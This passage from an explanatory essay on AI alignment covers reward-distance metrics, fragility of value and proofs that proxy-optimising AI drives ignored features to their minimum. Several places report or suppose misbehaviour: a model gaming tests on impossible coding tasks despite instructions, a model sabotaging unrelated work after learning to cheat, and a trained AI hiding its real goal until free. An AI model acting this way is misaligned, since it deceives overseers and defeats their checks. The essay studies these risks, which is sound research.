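Here ‖R‖ is the overall size of the human reward, and K describes how well the sample covers what the AI will do. At every moment, each transition must be at most K times as likely under either goal's best policy as it is in the sample. If the sample leaves out something the AI would do, no finite K exists and the theorem doesn't apply.

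With good coverage, regret shrinks to zero as the distance does, but the bound is loose for distances that aren't tiny. If every reward is either +1 or −1 and K is 10, the largest possible regret is 2/(1 − γ), and the bound is lower than that only when the EPIC distance is below 1/80.

An experiment by Gleave and colleagues shows why coverage matters. A simulated object had to get round a wall to reach a goal. They compared several learned reward functions with the true one, along with Mirage, a reward function they designed to make the method produce a misleading result. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot across the wall from the object, where the reward is higher than at the goal. They measured the distances on movements from random exploration, then on a mixture of random and expert movements, and then trained an AI on each reward function.

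| Reward used for training | Distance, random exploration | Distance, mixed movements | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, by state | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, by state and action | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
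| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

For the four learned rewards, small distances went with good results and large distances with bad ones. When the distance was measured using random exploration, Mirage, which is goal A in a maze, looked closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards did, because random exploration rarely reached the false spot. Yet the AI trained on Mirage did about as badly as the worst of them. The mixed movements reached the spot often enough to show the difference, but Gleave and colleagues already knew there was a spot to look for.

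EPIC has no matching lower bound on regret, so a large distance doesn't imply any harm. Gleave and colleagues prove that no distance between rewards gives such a bound in every environment. For example, if the world moves to a random state whatever the AI does, every policy is equally good, so the AI's policy has zero regret however different its goal is from the human one.

The averages in EPIC's first stage also include transitions that could never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward gives unreliable scores for such transitions, and proposes a variant, DARD, that accounts for how the environment works.

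### STARC

Skalse and colleagues looked for a distance that is small when regret is small and large when regret could be large. Their STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics are all computed in three steps.

1. Remove every difference in reward that can't affect which policy is better. This covers potential shaping, and also the way a reward is spread over an action's possible results. An AI that maximises expected reward doesn't care whether an action pays 5 for certain or pays 10 half the time and nothing otherwise.
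2. Divide by the size of what remains, so that rescaling makes no difference.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

In symbols, with c for the first step, n for the measure of size and m for the final distance:

d(R₁, R₂) = m( c(R₁) / n(c(R₁)), c(R₂) / n(c(R₂)) )

One version of c takes the expected reward of an action, subtracts the value of the current state and adds the discounted value of the next state. Both values are calculated for a fixed policy, such as acting at random. Each goal can then be pictured as an arrow, and the distance depends on the angle between the arrows but not on their lengths. The distance is zero exactly when the two goals rank all policies in the same order.

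Skalse and colleagues then prove two bounds on how much a change of policy can lose by the human reward, R₁, when the AI's reward is R₂. They measure this loss as a share of the difference between the highest and lowest R₁ totals any policy could achieve. Whenever R₂ favours a change from one policy to another, the loss is at most U × d, where d is the distance between the two rewards and U is a constant. There is also always some change that R₂ favours, or at least doesn't oppose, for which the loss is at least L × d, where L is another constant.

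EPIC fails the first of these tests because its bound compares regret with the size of the rewards instead of with how much the AI's choices can change the total reward. If those choices change the total only slightly, regret can be small relative to the rewards even when the AI loses nearly all the reward that depended on its choices.

STARC also did better in experiments. Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions and compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation with actual regret was 0.78 for EPIC and DARD, 0.86 for a STARC metric built in a similar way, and 0.87 for one that measured size and distance differently. In a continuous simulation, they had to estimate the distance by sampling, and the results were less accurate: 0.90 for two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is zero, and 1.71 for two opposite ones. The rewards in between still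 came out in the expected order.

The lower bound guarantees only that a harmful change exists, but the AI may never face the choice that leads to it. For example, if outcome 10 were out of reach, an AI with goal B would pick outcome 1 over outcome 9 and lose all 8 points at stake, so goal B should count as far from the human goal. But if the AI can choose any outcome, it picks outcome 10 and does no harm.

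Even for worst-case losses, STARC doesn't always rank two goals correctly. We can apply the same method to the ten outcomes by centring each set of scores on zero, scaling it to length one and taking the straight-line distance, which runs from 0 for identical goals to 2 for opposite ones. This gives 1.04 for A and 1.71 for B. But the worst swap under A, from outcome 10 to outcome 1, loses all 9 points, while the worst direct swap under B loses 8. This is consistent with the theorems. They guarantee that one goal has a larger worst-case loss than another if its distance is more than U/L times as great, but U can be much larger than L, and below that ratio the order isn't guaranteed.

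A STARC distance also depends on what each action leads to in a particular environment. If an AI gained new abilities, the distance between its goal and the human goal could change even if its goal stayed the same.

### Regret as the distance

Since people care about regret, we could define the goal gap directly as regret, without the intermediate measures. A larger gap would then always mean a greater loss, but only because the gap and the loss would be the same number. Premise 3 would be true by definition, and the argument from degree would lose its only claim about how goals relate to harm.

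Regret would also be a strange measure of goals, because it can change when nobody's preferences do, including the AI's. If outcome 10 became unavailable, for example, B's regret would jump from 0 to 8. And for an AI powerful enough to worry about, nobody could measure the gap until the AI had acted.

Skalse and colleagues prove that any distance that bounds worst-case regret from both above and below, in their sense, is equivalent to a STARC metric up to constant factors, so no fundamentally different distance gives both bounds. A measure that doesn't bound regret, like the share of outcomes in dispute, gives premise 3 some content but leaves it open to counterexamples like A and B. Correlation across all ten outcomes does bound regret, because the STARC distance worked out above for A and B is √(2(1 − ρ)). But its bounds are loose enough that A correlates better with the human scores than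 B does and still does more harm when the AI can choose freely. A distance is therefore a reliable guide to harm only if it bounds regret, and it is of little use if those bounds are loose.

STARC is still informative, because we could calculate the distance between two reward functions before any AI optimises either of them. To do so, we would need both functions. Researchers write the true reward themselves for benchmark tasks, but nobody has written down the human reward function, and the AI's actual objective may be no easier to find.

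### Measuring what language models prefer

Recent studies try to recover at least the AI's side of the comparison. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeated each question with the options swapped, then fitted a utility function in which every outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) to allow for inconsistent answers. If Φ is the standard bell-curve function that turns a number into a probability, then:

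probability of choosing x over y = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Such a function fitted the choices of more capable models better. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, like the preferences of Omohundro's traveller. Larger models also had more similar utilities to one another, as measured by cosine similarity, which is closely related to correlation.

That similarity measure compares AIs with each other. To compare models with humans, Mazeika and colleagues mostly used simulations, including politicians played by a language model and a citizens' assembly with profiles drawn from US census data. They also calculated exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model would trade for a life in another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implicitly valued one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States. That is a real gap from almost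 any human objective, but it comes from answers to hypothetical questions. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time. None of these methods measures how much people would lose if a model with any real power acted on its fitted utilities.

It also isn't clear that each model has a single utility function to measure. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models similar questions about 50 outcomes, either on their own or as part of a task such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The overall rankings barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The exchange rates changed much more. For the median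 pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. To make the rates comparable, Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero in every context, since ratios are only meaningful with a common zero.

Two sets of preferences can correlate at 0.96 and still imply very different trade-offs between goods, and an AI that has to divide resources acts on those trade-offs. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. With no task, it did so for none of them. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the model's preferences shift with the task or its answers reflect what it predicts each kind of reader expects. Until researchers can tell which is true, a distance computed from such answers may not reflect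 the goal the AI actually pursues.

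## The argument that a small gap ruins almost everything

The guarantee that regret is at most 2ε protects people only if the AI's scores are close to theirs for every outcome it could bring about. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human value is fragile, and that an AI whose goals capture most of what people care about could still produce a future with almost nothing of worth in it. His argument has four steps:

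1. Human value has many parts. Among other things, people want conscious beings who enjoy their lives, have new experiences, make real discoveries and choose freely.
2. These things will fill the future only if something that values them works to bring them about.
3. Some parts are essential, and losing one of them leaves the rest nearly worthless.
4. An AI that lacks an essential part has no reason to restore it.

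One objection to step 2 is that any intelligent agent would get bored, since one that never tries anything new will miss better options. Yudkowsky replies that an agent needs to explore only enough to find a good option, after which it does best by its own standards to repeat that option forever. He sees wanting novelty for its own sake as a peculiarity of how humans evolved. He would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures we couldn't understand, but he thinks that wanting such a galaxy is itself a human value, and that an AI without that value wouldn't create one.

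On its own, step 2 implies only that nobody will be optimising the future for human values. Birds live in many places that nobody designed for them, and some of what we value could also survive by accident. To conclude that almost nothing we value will survive, we also have to assume that good lives need matter and energy, and that an AI with other goals would use that matter and energy for something else.

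Yudkowsky supports step 3 with examples. An AI with every human value except a dislike of repetition might replay one superb experience until the end of time. An AI that cared about our feelings but not about what they refer to might make people feel they had helped a friend when they had helped nobody. A third might value everything except consciousness and fill the universe with machines that make real discoveries that no one enjoys. He isn't sure that the last case is possible. He claims only that "more than one possible" loss of a value would be fatal, not that every such loss would be.

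These examples depend on moral judgements that not everyone shares. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith mentions friends who would accept endless repetition of the best experiences, or life in a machine that supplies experiences without the real events. By Yudkowsky's standard, these friends' values would ruin the future. The consciousness example is stronger, because far fewer people would see any point in a universe where nobody feels anything.

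### Leaving a value out and getting it slightly wrong

All three examples remove a value completely. Grace objects that this makes "fragile" an odd word for the problem, because a thing can depend on each of its parts without being sensitive to small changes in them.

Suppose an AI spends a share p of a fixed budget on pleasure and the remaining share n on novelty, and the result is worth 4 × p × n to people. An even split is best and gives a value of 1. An AI that maximises only pleasure spends everything on it, which gives a value of 0. An AI that maximises p^0.55 × n^0.45 gives pleasure slightly more weight than people do. It spends 55% of the budget on pleasure, which gives a value of 4 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.99. Both goods are essential here, as step 3 requires, but the slight error in weighting reduces the value by only 1%.

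Yudkowsky sometimes makes the stronger claim that even slight errors are fatal. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if we had an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value an AI created from it would fall rapidly. That may well be true, but a small change to a description can be a large change to the goal, as with the flipped minus sign.

Small errors in the goal itself can also do great damage if value falls steeply in some directions. For example, a world's value might be 1 − 0.01x² − 100y², where x and y measure how far it is from the best world in two respects. An error of 0.1 in x lowers the value by 0.0001, but the same error in y lowers it by 1, to zero. People might care about x as little as they do about the colour of future buildings, and about y as much as they do about whether anyone in them is conscious. Whether value is fragile therefore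 depends on which errors an AI is likely to make.

The harm from a flawed goal also depends on how hard the AI optimises and whether people can still correct it. Fragility is how much worse the future gets when the goal changes a little and everything else, including these two conditions, stays fixed. An AI that searches for the single outcome it ranks highest might cause a disaster with a goal that would be harmless in an AI that picks at random from the top tenth of ordinary plans. Some disagreements about fragility are really about these conditions. Two people can agree about human values, and even about how to measure distance from them, while one expects a single AI to take over within days and the other expects thousands of systems that people can repair.

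We can set those forecasts aside if we assume a fixed range of outcomes an AI could reach, then ask whether the outcome that best fits its goals is also nearly the best for people. We still need the forecasts to choose that range.

### Why near-agreement might come apart

Carlsmith looks for a formal argument that slight errors are fatal. The closest he finds is extremal Goodhart, a version of Goodhart's law (the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it). In rough outline, a slightly wrong utility function correlates with the true one within a limited range of options, but an AI that optimises hard enough searches a far larger range, where the correlation breaks down. The option that scores highest on the wrong function is then no better, on average, than one picked at random. A random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing to people, so the outcome the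 AI chooses probably is too.

For example, suppose that people's ordinary options are worth between 0 and 1, and that the AI scores each of them within 0.01 of its value. Suppose there are also a vast number of arrangements of matter that nobody has ever seen. Nearly all of these are worth 0 to people, but the AI scores them anywhere from 0 to 100, with no relation to their value. If the AI can choose only among the ordinary options, it picks one worth at most 0.02 less than the best of them. If it can also choose any of the unseen arrangements, it picks one that it scores close to 100, which is most likely worth 0 to people.

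The disaster follows from the assumption that the AI's scores have nothing to do with human value outside the ordinary range. If they stayed within 0.01 of human value there too, the limit of 0.02 would still hold. Carlsmith admits that the argument isn't airtight and that we need to say much more about when and why the correlation breaks down. The AI's goal may also never have been "slightly wrong". Its largest disagreement with human value is about 100 points, so by that measure the gap was enormous all along, as it was for goal A.

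Carlsmith does give some reasons to expect a breakdown. One, which he takes from Yudkowsky, is that contact with the world corrects false beliefs but not goals. Someone with a wrong belief about bridges will see a bridge fall down, but nothing similar corrects a goal that fits every case in training and goes wrong elsewhere. Another is that human moral views already diverge at the extremes. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians care about reducing suffering. With unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second would empty it, even though they have a great deal in common, down to their styles of thinking and the blogs they read.

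If every slight difference in values were fatal, though, Carlsmith's problem with giving another person unlimited power would apply even to close allies. Classical utilitarians might split into factions with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, and each faction would see the others' ideal universe as worthless. You couldn't trust yourself after reading a book or falling in love, since your values might have shifted a little. Carlsmith says the reasoning leads here, but he doesn't attribute the conclusion to Yudkowsky or endorse it himself. He thinks plenty of people, given that much power, would create something far better than a universe of paperclips.

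Supporters of the extremal Goodhart argument could reply that people's values would converge if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. If he is right about how well other people would do, and their values wouldn't all converge, then some differences in values don't ruin the outcome, even under extreme optimisation. Supporters would then have to explain why extremal Goodhart would apply to the differences between people and AIs.

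Carlsmith also suspects that much of the danger in this scenario comes from giving any single agent complete control. People with different values live together partly because laws, incentives and rival powers stop any of them from imposing their ideal universe on the rest. But having several powerful AIs instead of one wouldn't be enough to protect us, because an AI that wanted staples and another that wanted thumbtacks might strike a bargain that left nothing for us.

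### Faces without noses

Grace thinks that omitting boredom is the kind of mistake a person makes when writing down human values from memory. She compares it to a child forgetting the nose when drawing a face. Machine learning systems that generate faces learn from photographs and hardly ever leave out a nose. Grace shows eight generated portraits that she didn't select for quality, and all look like ordinary people. She says she once saw one whose face was neon green goo, but she expects that developers could make such failures very rare.

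She suggests that if an AI learned values as well as it learns faces, it might act on her values better than she does. More training data should shrink the remaining error. People also learn their values partly from examples, so an AI's errors might be about as large as the differences between people. Even one person could end up with somewhat different values depending on how a period of reflection went, so a slightly misaligned AI might have values that person could have reached.

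Grace also finds it hard to describe a slight difference that would be catastrophic. She asks whether it would be a disaster if an AI had a slightly different concept of justice, or gave a little too much weight to satisfaction compared with joy. The most worrying possibility she raises is that an AI might look at how little people do to change the world, conclude that they like it as it is, and crush every attempt to improve it.

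However, a face generator is built to produce typical faces, not to find the most facelike image possible. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, they tend to get noise and repeating patterns that no person would recognise. An AI that imitates decent people is like the face generator, but one that searches all possible futures for the one that scores highest on its learned idea of value is more like those researchers, and could find a future that no person would recognise as good. Grace's comparison is therefore much better evidence about AIs that stay close to the behaviour they learned from than about the maximiser in premise 1. A defender of her view could answer that an AI can keep refining its idea of value as its abilities grow, by learning from people as new situations come up.

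People can also check a face at a glance, but they can't check an AI's conception of a good future that way, partly because they don't fully know what they would want in situations they have never faced. An engineer planning the longest bridge in the world wouldn't rely only on the record of shorter bridges. This uncertainty is a good reason to demand more evidence before giving an AI great power, but it doesn't make disaster likely, because something nobody has properly checked may still be safe.

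Grace concedes a more serious problem. Training might produce an AI that has some other goal and pretends to have the intended one until it is free to act. Its real goal could then be almost anything, so no one could infer the size of the goal gap from how accurately it had learned human values.

Her remaining doubt is about step 4. A seriously flawed goal does permanent damage only if people can't correct it in time, and Grace has argued that this depends on whether AI's influence grows faster than people can fix its mistakes. Laws and social pressure already restrain companies and political movements whose goals differ from most people's, but an AI that became stronger than everyone else combined, even slowly, could escape both.

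### How far below the best is still good?

A future could also lose almost all its potential value without anything going obviously wrong. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how many of the futures humanity might reach would come close to the best. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, where "best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A "mostly-great" future is worth more than 0.5. Getting a future worth 0.5 for certain is as good as a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction.

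The argument's main example is a "common-sense utopia". At any time, a hundred billion people are alive, all wonderfully happy and free to do nearly anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals suffer very little. Whether this future is mostly great depends on how value grows with the resources a civilisation uses.

| How value grows | What would lose most of it | Is common-sense utopia mostly great? |
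|---|---|---|
| In proportion to resources, with no limit | Leaving most of the reachable universe unused, or using it in any but the best ways | No |
| Up to a limit on the value of the whole universe | Much the same, as humanity's share of the universe is tiny | No |
| Up to a low limit on humanity's contribution, counting good and bad separately | Bad uses of about one part in 10²² of all resources | Yes |
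| Up to a low limit on humanity's contribution, after subtracting bad from good | Enough bad to cancel most of the good | Yes |

On the first of these views, size alone rules out common-sense utopia. The reachable universe has about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the value of the best future. The figure of one part in 10²² comes from *Better Futures*, the Forethought series that includes the essay. If one star system of happy people gets more than halfway to the limit on good, then one star system of misery in a civilisation spread across the universe gets more than halfway to the limit on bad.

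Only the last view in the table is what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "easygoing", and they find it implausible. On that view, if a million galaxies of good exactly cancelled a million galaxies of bad, adding one happy star system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one. They conclude that most plausible views are "fussy", meaning that few of the futures we might reach without aiming for the best would be mostly great.

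They also suggest that the value of a future may work like a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Forethought gives an example with six factors, scored 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021 because of the single low score. Consider a simple model with five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48, and one at the 75th percentile only 0.034. About 1.5% of futures are worth at least 0.24, half the value at the 99.9th percentile.

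In the product model, omitting a factor is disastrous, as in Yudkowsky's examples, but small errors do much less damage. If each of the five factors falls 1% short of perfect, the product is still 0.95. Such errors cause a large loss only when there are many factors. With a hundred, each 1% short, the product falls to 0.37. Whether slight errors ruin the future therefore depends partly on how many separate things people value, which nobody has reliably counted.

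Moorhouse and MacAskill describe futures in which nobody makes a serious effort to reach the best outcome. An AI that optimised a nearly correct version of human values would be making such an effort, so their rarity figures don't apply to it directly. But they also expect the very best uses of resources to be far better than nearly all the others, which is more relevant here. They cite a preliminary survey in which over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next. If value falls that steeply, an AI that filled the universe with the second-best kind of experience would lose at least half of the possible value. But intensity isn't the same as value, and the respondents were comparing moments in their own lives.

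A future can be good even if it loses nearly all of the possible value. In an illustrative comparison, Moorhouse and MacAskill give common-sense utopia a score of 0.8 on a view with a low limit on value and 0.0001 on a view with no limit. On the unlimited view, its regret is 0.9999, almost the same as the regret from extinction, even though a hundred billion people are living wonderful lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill call futures like this "truly wonderful, in absolute terms". A contributor to *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against picturing them as barren or neutral, because even our own world without any of its harm and pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

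Yudkowsky describes a future so empty that we wouldn't mourn its loss, while they allow that a future can fall far short of the best and still be much better than the world today. Even if a small gap eliminated 99.99% of the possible value, either future could still result.

The unlimited view also has consequences that many people would reject. With the scores above, a 1% chance of the best future and a 99% chance of extinction is worth 0.01, a hundred times as much as a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that such views can seem fanatical, but add that calling a gamble more valuable doesn't commit anyone to taking it. They still think the fairest ways of weighing moral views against each other give the unlimited ones more influence. Anyone who disagrees has less reason to think that a modest shortfall from the best use of the universe would be a disaster.

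### Knowing what people value and acting on it

When Yudkowsky wrote about the fragility of value, nobody knew how to convey a concept such as happiness to a computer. In 2014, Bostrom still described a programmer who wanted an AI to promote happiness and would have to define it in terms of mathematical operators and memory addresses. Because programmers would have to list human values this way, it was easy to imagine them leaving one out.

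Language models learn such concepts from the way people use words. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. Anthropic then developed a method in which a model generates much of its own training data, guided by principles written in plain English. Current models can usually infer the purpose of a request as well as its literal meaning. If a child asks for directions to the farm where the family dog went to live, a model can work out that the dog has probably died and suggest asking a parent.

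By 2026, this had given optimists a reply to the fragility argument. Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, and they no longer have to write down every human value. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing picks up how people think about boredom, friendship and the difference between making a discovery and only feeling that one has, so its values, to the extent it has any, should start out close to human ones. Optimists can admit that models still break their rules when users trick them, and that human values are far from perfect, but they see these as problems researchers can now study and reduce.

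This is good evidence against the idea that an AI would fail to notice an important value, but weaker evidence about what the AI would pursue. A con artist can understand a victim's hopes, and a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would presumably understand human values better than we do, because that would help it predict us. The goal gap depends on whether the AI's knowledge of human values determines its choices.

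Present models act on what they know about people's wishes only some of the time. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5, a model it released in 2025, programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Even when told to report the problem and not to write code that merely passed the tests, the model cheated 35% of the time. The instructions were plain, so the model probably didn't misunderstand them. Anthropic also found in 2025 that a model that learned to cheat in training went on to sabotage unrelated work, but that this didn't happen if developers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The two versions behaved differently, though they probably differed little in what they knew about human values.

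Both results are evidence against inferring a model's goals from its answers to moral questions. They don't show that these models have terrible hidden goals, since a model may cheat because training rewarded passing tests and still behave well almost everywhere else. Developers could have an AI ask a language model what people would want before it acted, but even if the advice were excellent, the AI would still need a reason of its own to follow it.

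## Goals that leave out or misweigh something people value

Yudkowsky gives examples of a missing value, such as a dislike of repetition, but leaves readers to judge how bad the resulting future would be. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell build a formal model and use it to prove what happens to anything the AI's objective leaves out, and when the omission harms people more than the AI's work benefits them.

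### What happens to a feature the AI ignores

The model describes a world by its features, numbers that each measure something people want more of. It has four parts:

1. People's utility function rises with every feature.
2. A resource limit rules out having a lot of everything. Every feature uses up some of the limit, so more of one thing eventually means less of another.
3. Each feature has a lower bound, the smallest amount of it that can exist.
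4. The AI's proxy rises with some of the features and ignores the rest.

The AI changes the world gradually, by any route that stays within the limit, until its proxy score is as high as the limit allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every feature left out of the proxy ends at its lower bound.

If an ignored feature is above its lower bound, the AI can lower it slightly without changing its score. This frees resources that the AI can spend on a feature it does count, which raises the score. The score is therefore at its highest only when every ignored feature is at its lower bound.

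The proof works only if lowering one feature always frees resources for others. This excludes cases where one feature depends on another. For example, an AI that values only the size of the harvest has a reason to keep bees alive, because they pollinate crops. The assumption becomes more realistic if the AI finds a way to pollinate crops that uses fewer resources than keeping bees.

The result also covers proxies that people don't value in themselves. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that the proof assumes the AI's score rises with the features it counts, but doesn't assume that people's utility does. If people care about health and the AI counts steps, health is an ignored feature, and the AI drives it to its minimum even if healthier people walked more before the AI started optimising. Neth offers this as one reason a proxy that correlates with the human objective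 can stop doing so once an AI optimises it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a system that recommends content. People value four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. This limit represents limited attention and screen space. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

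The best possible state has 5 of each feature, for a total of 20. Suppose the system starts with 3 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 18. As the AI shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the two features it counts, it can pass through the best state. It then continues until revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each, and diversity and well-being fall to zero if their lower bounds are zero. The proxy score rises throughout, from 6 to 10 to 14.1, while the value to people rises from 18 to 20 and then falls to 14.1. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted their version of the example, value eventually fell below its starting point whichever two features they put in the proxy.

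### One omission under three value functions

Driving a feature to its minimum isn't always bad. Suppose an AI splits 100 units of a resource between two goods, x and y, but counts only x. It gives all 100 units to x, leaving none for y. How much people lose depends on how they value the two goods together.

| Value to people | Value at the best split | Value as the AI finishes |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 100 | 100 |
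| √x + √y | 14.1 | 10 |
| ln x + ln y | 7.8 | Falls without limit as y nears zero |

In the first case, one more unit of x makes up for one less of y, so people lose nothing. In the second, each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before, so people would prefer an even split, and they lose 29% of the value it would give them. In the third, the last units of y matter so much that no amount of x can make up for losing them. The value is 4.6 when one unit of y is left, about 0 when a hundredth of a unit is left, and −9.2 when a millionth is left.

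In all three cases, the AI has the same objective, does the same thing, and ignores the same things. We therefore can't predict how much harm to expect from a list of what it ignores. We need to know how readily people would give up y to get more x.

The number of goods an AI ignores can also matter. Suppose ten goods share 100 units, and the value to people is the sum of the goods' square roots. The best split is worth 31.6. An AI that ignores one good and splits the units evenly among the other nine achieves 30.0, a loss of 5%. Ignoring five goods loses 29%, and ignoring nine loses 68%. Harm grows steadily with the gap, as premise 3 requires. If we use logarithms instead of square roots, ignoring even one good pushes value down without limit.

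Yudkowsky and Grace could therefore each be right about some values. Losing one kind of music might be like losing one of ten goods in the square-root case, while losing consciousness might be like losing one in the logarithmic case.

### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a general condition for unlimited loss. For each level of value u, there is a set of worlds that fit within the resource limit and are worth at least u to people, setting the lower bounds aside for now. The condition is that every such set is compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its own edges. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worth less than u.

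They prove that this condition holds exactly when every incomplete proxy can lead to arbitrarily large losses of value. That is, for any level u and any feature the AI ignores, the AI will eventually push value down to u or below if that feature's lower bound is low enough.

The main step of the proof resembles the earlier one:

1. Among the worlds worth at least u, compactness guarantees that one has the highest proxy score.
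2. Starting from that world, the AI can lower an ignored feature and spend the freed resources on one it counts, which gives a still higher score.
3. The world in step 1 had the highest score of any world worth at least u, so a world with a higher score must be worth less than u.

The condition holds if, among other things, the value added by each further unit of resource spent on a feature shrinks towards zero. This can happen because of diminishing returns or because increasing the feature takes more and more resources. The sum x + y with a fixed budget doesn't meet the condition, because people could exchange y for x forever at no loss. The logarithms behave as we would expect from the theorem, although strictly it requires a utility function that is also defined for negative amounts.

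### Why the condition is both too weak and too strong

Neth objects that the condition is too weak to show that an AI will make things worse. In one of his examples, people value happiness, x, and beauty, y, and the total value is x + y. The resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each extra unit of either uses twice as many resources as the last. Neither can fall below zero. The best world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An AI that counts only happiness ends with 4.25 of it and no beauty.

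If the world starts with 3 of each, its value falls from 6 to 4.25. But if it starts with 2 of each, its value rises from 4 to 4.25. The compactness condition holds and the AI's objective is the same in both cases. If beauty could fall to −10 instead of stopping at zero, the AI would push it there to gain less than 0.1 of happiness, and the total would drop to about −5.7.

Neth's other objection is that the condition is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a floor. If no world can be worth less than u, then the set of worlds worth at least u contains every world. The resource limit doesn't make that set bounded, since without lower bounds the features could be as negative as we like. Yet an AI could surely do harm by ignoring something people value even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

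The condition depends on both people's preferences and the numbers they attach to them. The utility functions xy and ln x + ln y rank every split with some of both goods in the same order. An AI that counts only x can lower xy only from 2,500 to 0, but it lowers ln x + ln y without limit. People with these two utility functions would disagree about such splits only when the outcome is uncertain, for example about whether a large gain in x could ever justify a small chance of having almost no y.

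### Worse than the best world, or worse than today

Neth proposes two replacement conditions. The weaker one, Minimal Balance, holds if every best possible world has more than the minimum of at least one feature the AI ignores. The AI drives all the ignored features to their minimum, so it can't end in a best world, and there is some regret. The split under x + y doesn't satisfy Minimal Balance, because giving everything to x is one of the best options. The split under √x + √y satisfies it, because the only best option is half and half.

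The stronger condition, Actual Balance, compares the result with the present world. It holds if some ignored feature is above its minimum today and every possible world where that feature is at its minimum is worse than today's. An AI that drives the feature to its minimum then leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing. Neth's example is a university department that measures its success by the number of papers it publishes. The department might do better by publishing more papers that are slightly less significant. But if it floods journals with variations on one paper, he thinks no number of publications could make up for that.

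These conditions match two of the baselines for harm, and Neth defines a measure of loss for each. "Ideal proxy loss" is the same as regret, and "actual proxy loss" is the value of the present world minus the value of the world the AI produces. In the example with happiness and beauty, the actual loss is 1.75 if the world starts with 3 of each and −0.25, a small gain, if it starts with 2 of each. The ideal loss is 2.4 in both cases.

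The two starting points differ in how much of the available resources people already use. With 3 of each, the world uses 16 of the 20 units, but with 2 of each it uses only 8. This difference also matters with the square roots. Suppose people can use only 40 of the 100 units and split them evenly, for a value of 8.9. An AI that puts all 100 units into x raises the value to 10, even though it destroys all the y. If people were already using all 100, any split with some of both goods would be worth more than 10, so the AI would make things worse. An AI that ignores something important could therefore improve on the present world by finding enough new resources, provided that people's values are like the square roots and not the logarithms.

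Neth supports Minimal Balance by comparing features to people bargaining over a fixed supply of goods. A fair bargain would presumably give something to those whom the AI's objective leaves out. He supports Actual Balance by arguing that the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded, so losing an important feature entirely would be worse than keeping things as they are. These claims are plausible for many features, but the mathematics doesn't establish them, and the assumption that losing a feature entirely would be worse than the status quo already provides most of the argument for harm. The theorem adds that an AI that ignores the feature will reduce it to its minimum if it optimises for long enough, but it puts no limit on how long that takes.

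Neither condition requires precise numbers, which is an advantage. Minimal Balance depends only on which worlds are best, and Actual Balance only on the ranking of worlds. For the same reason, neither measures how large the loss is. In another version of the example, Neth converts the total x + y to a scale from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve that leaves the ranking unchanged. Minimal Balance still holds and the AI makes the same mistake, but value falls only from about 0.999 to 0.986, so the regret is little more than 1% of the whole range.

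### Holding the ignored features still

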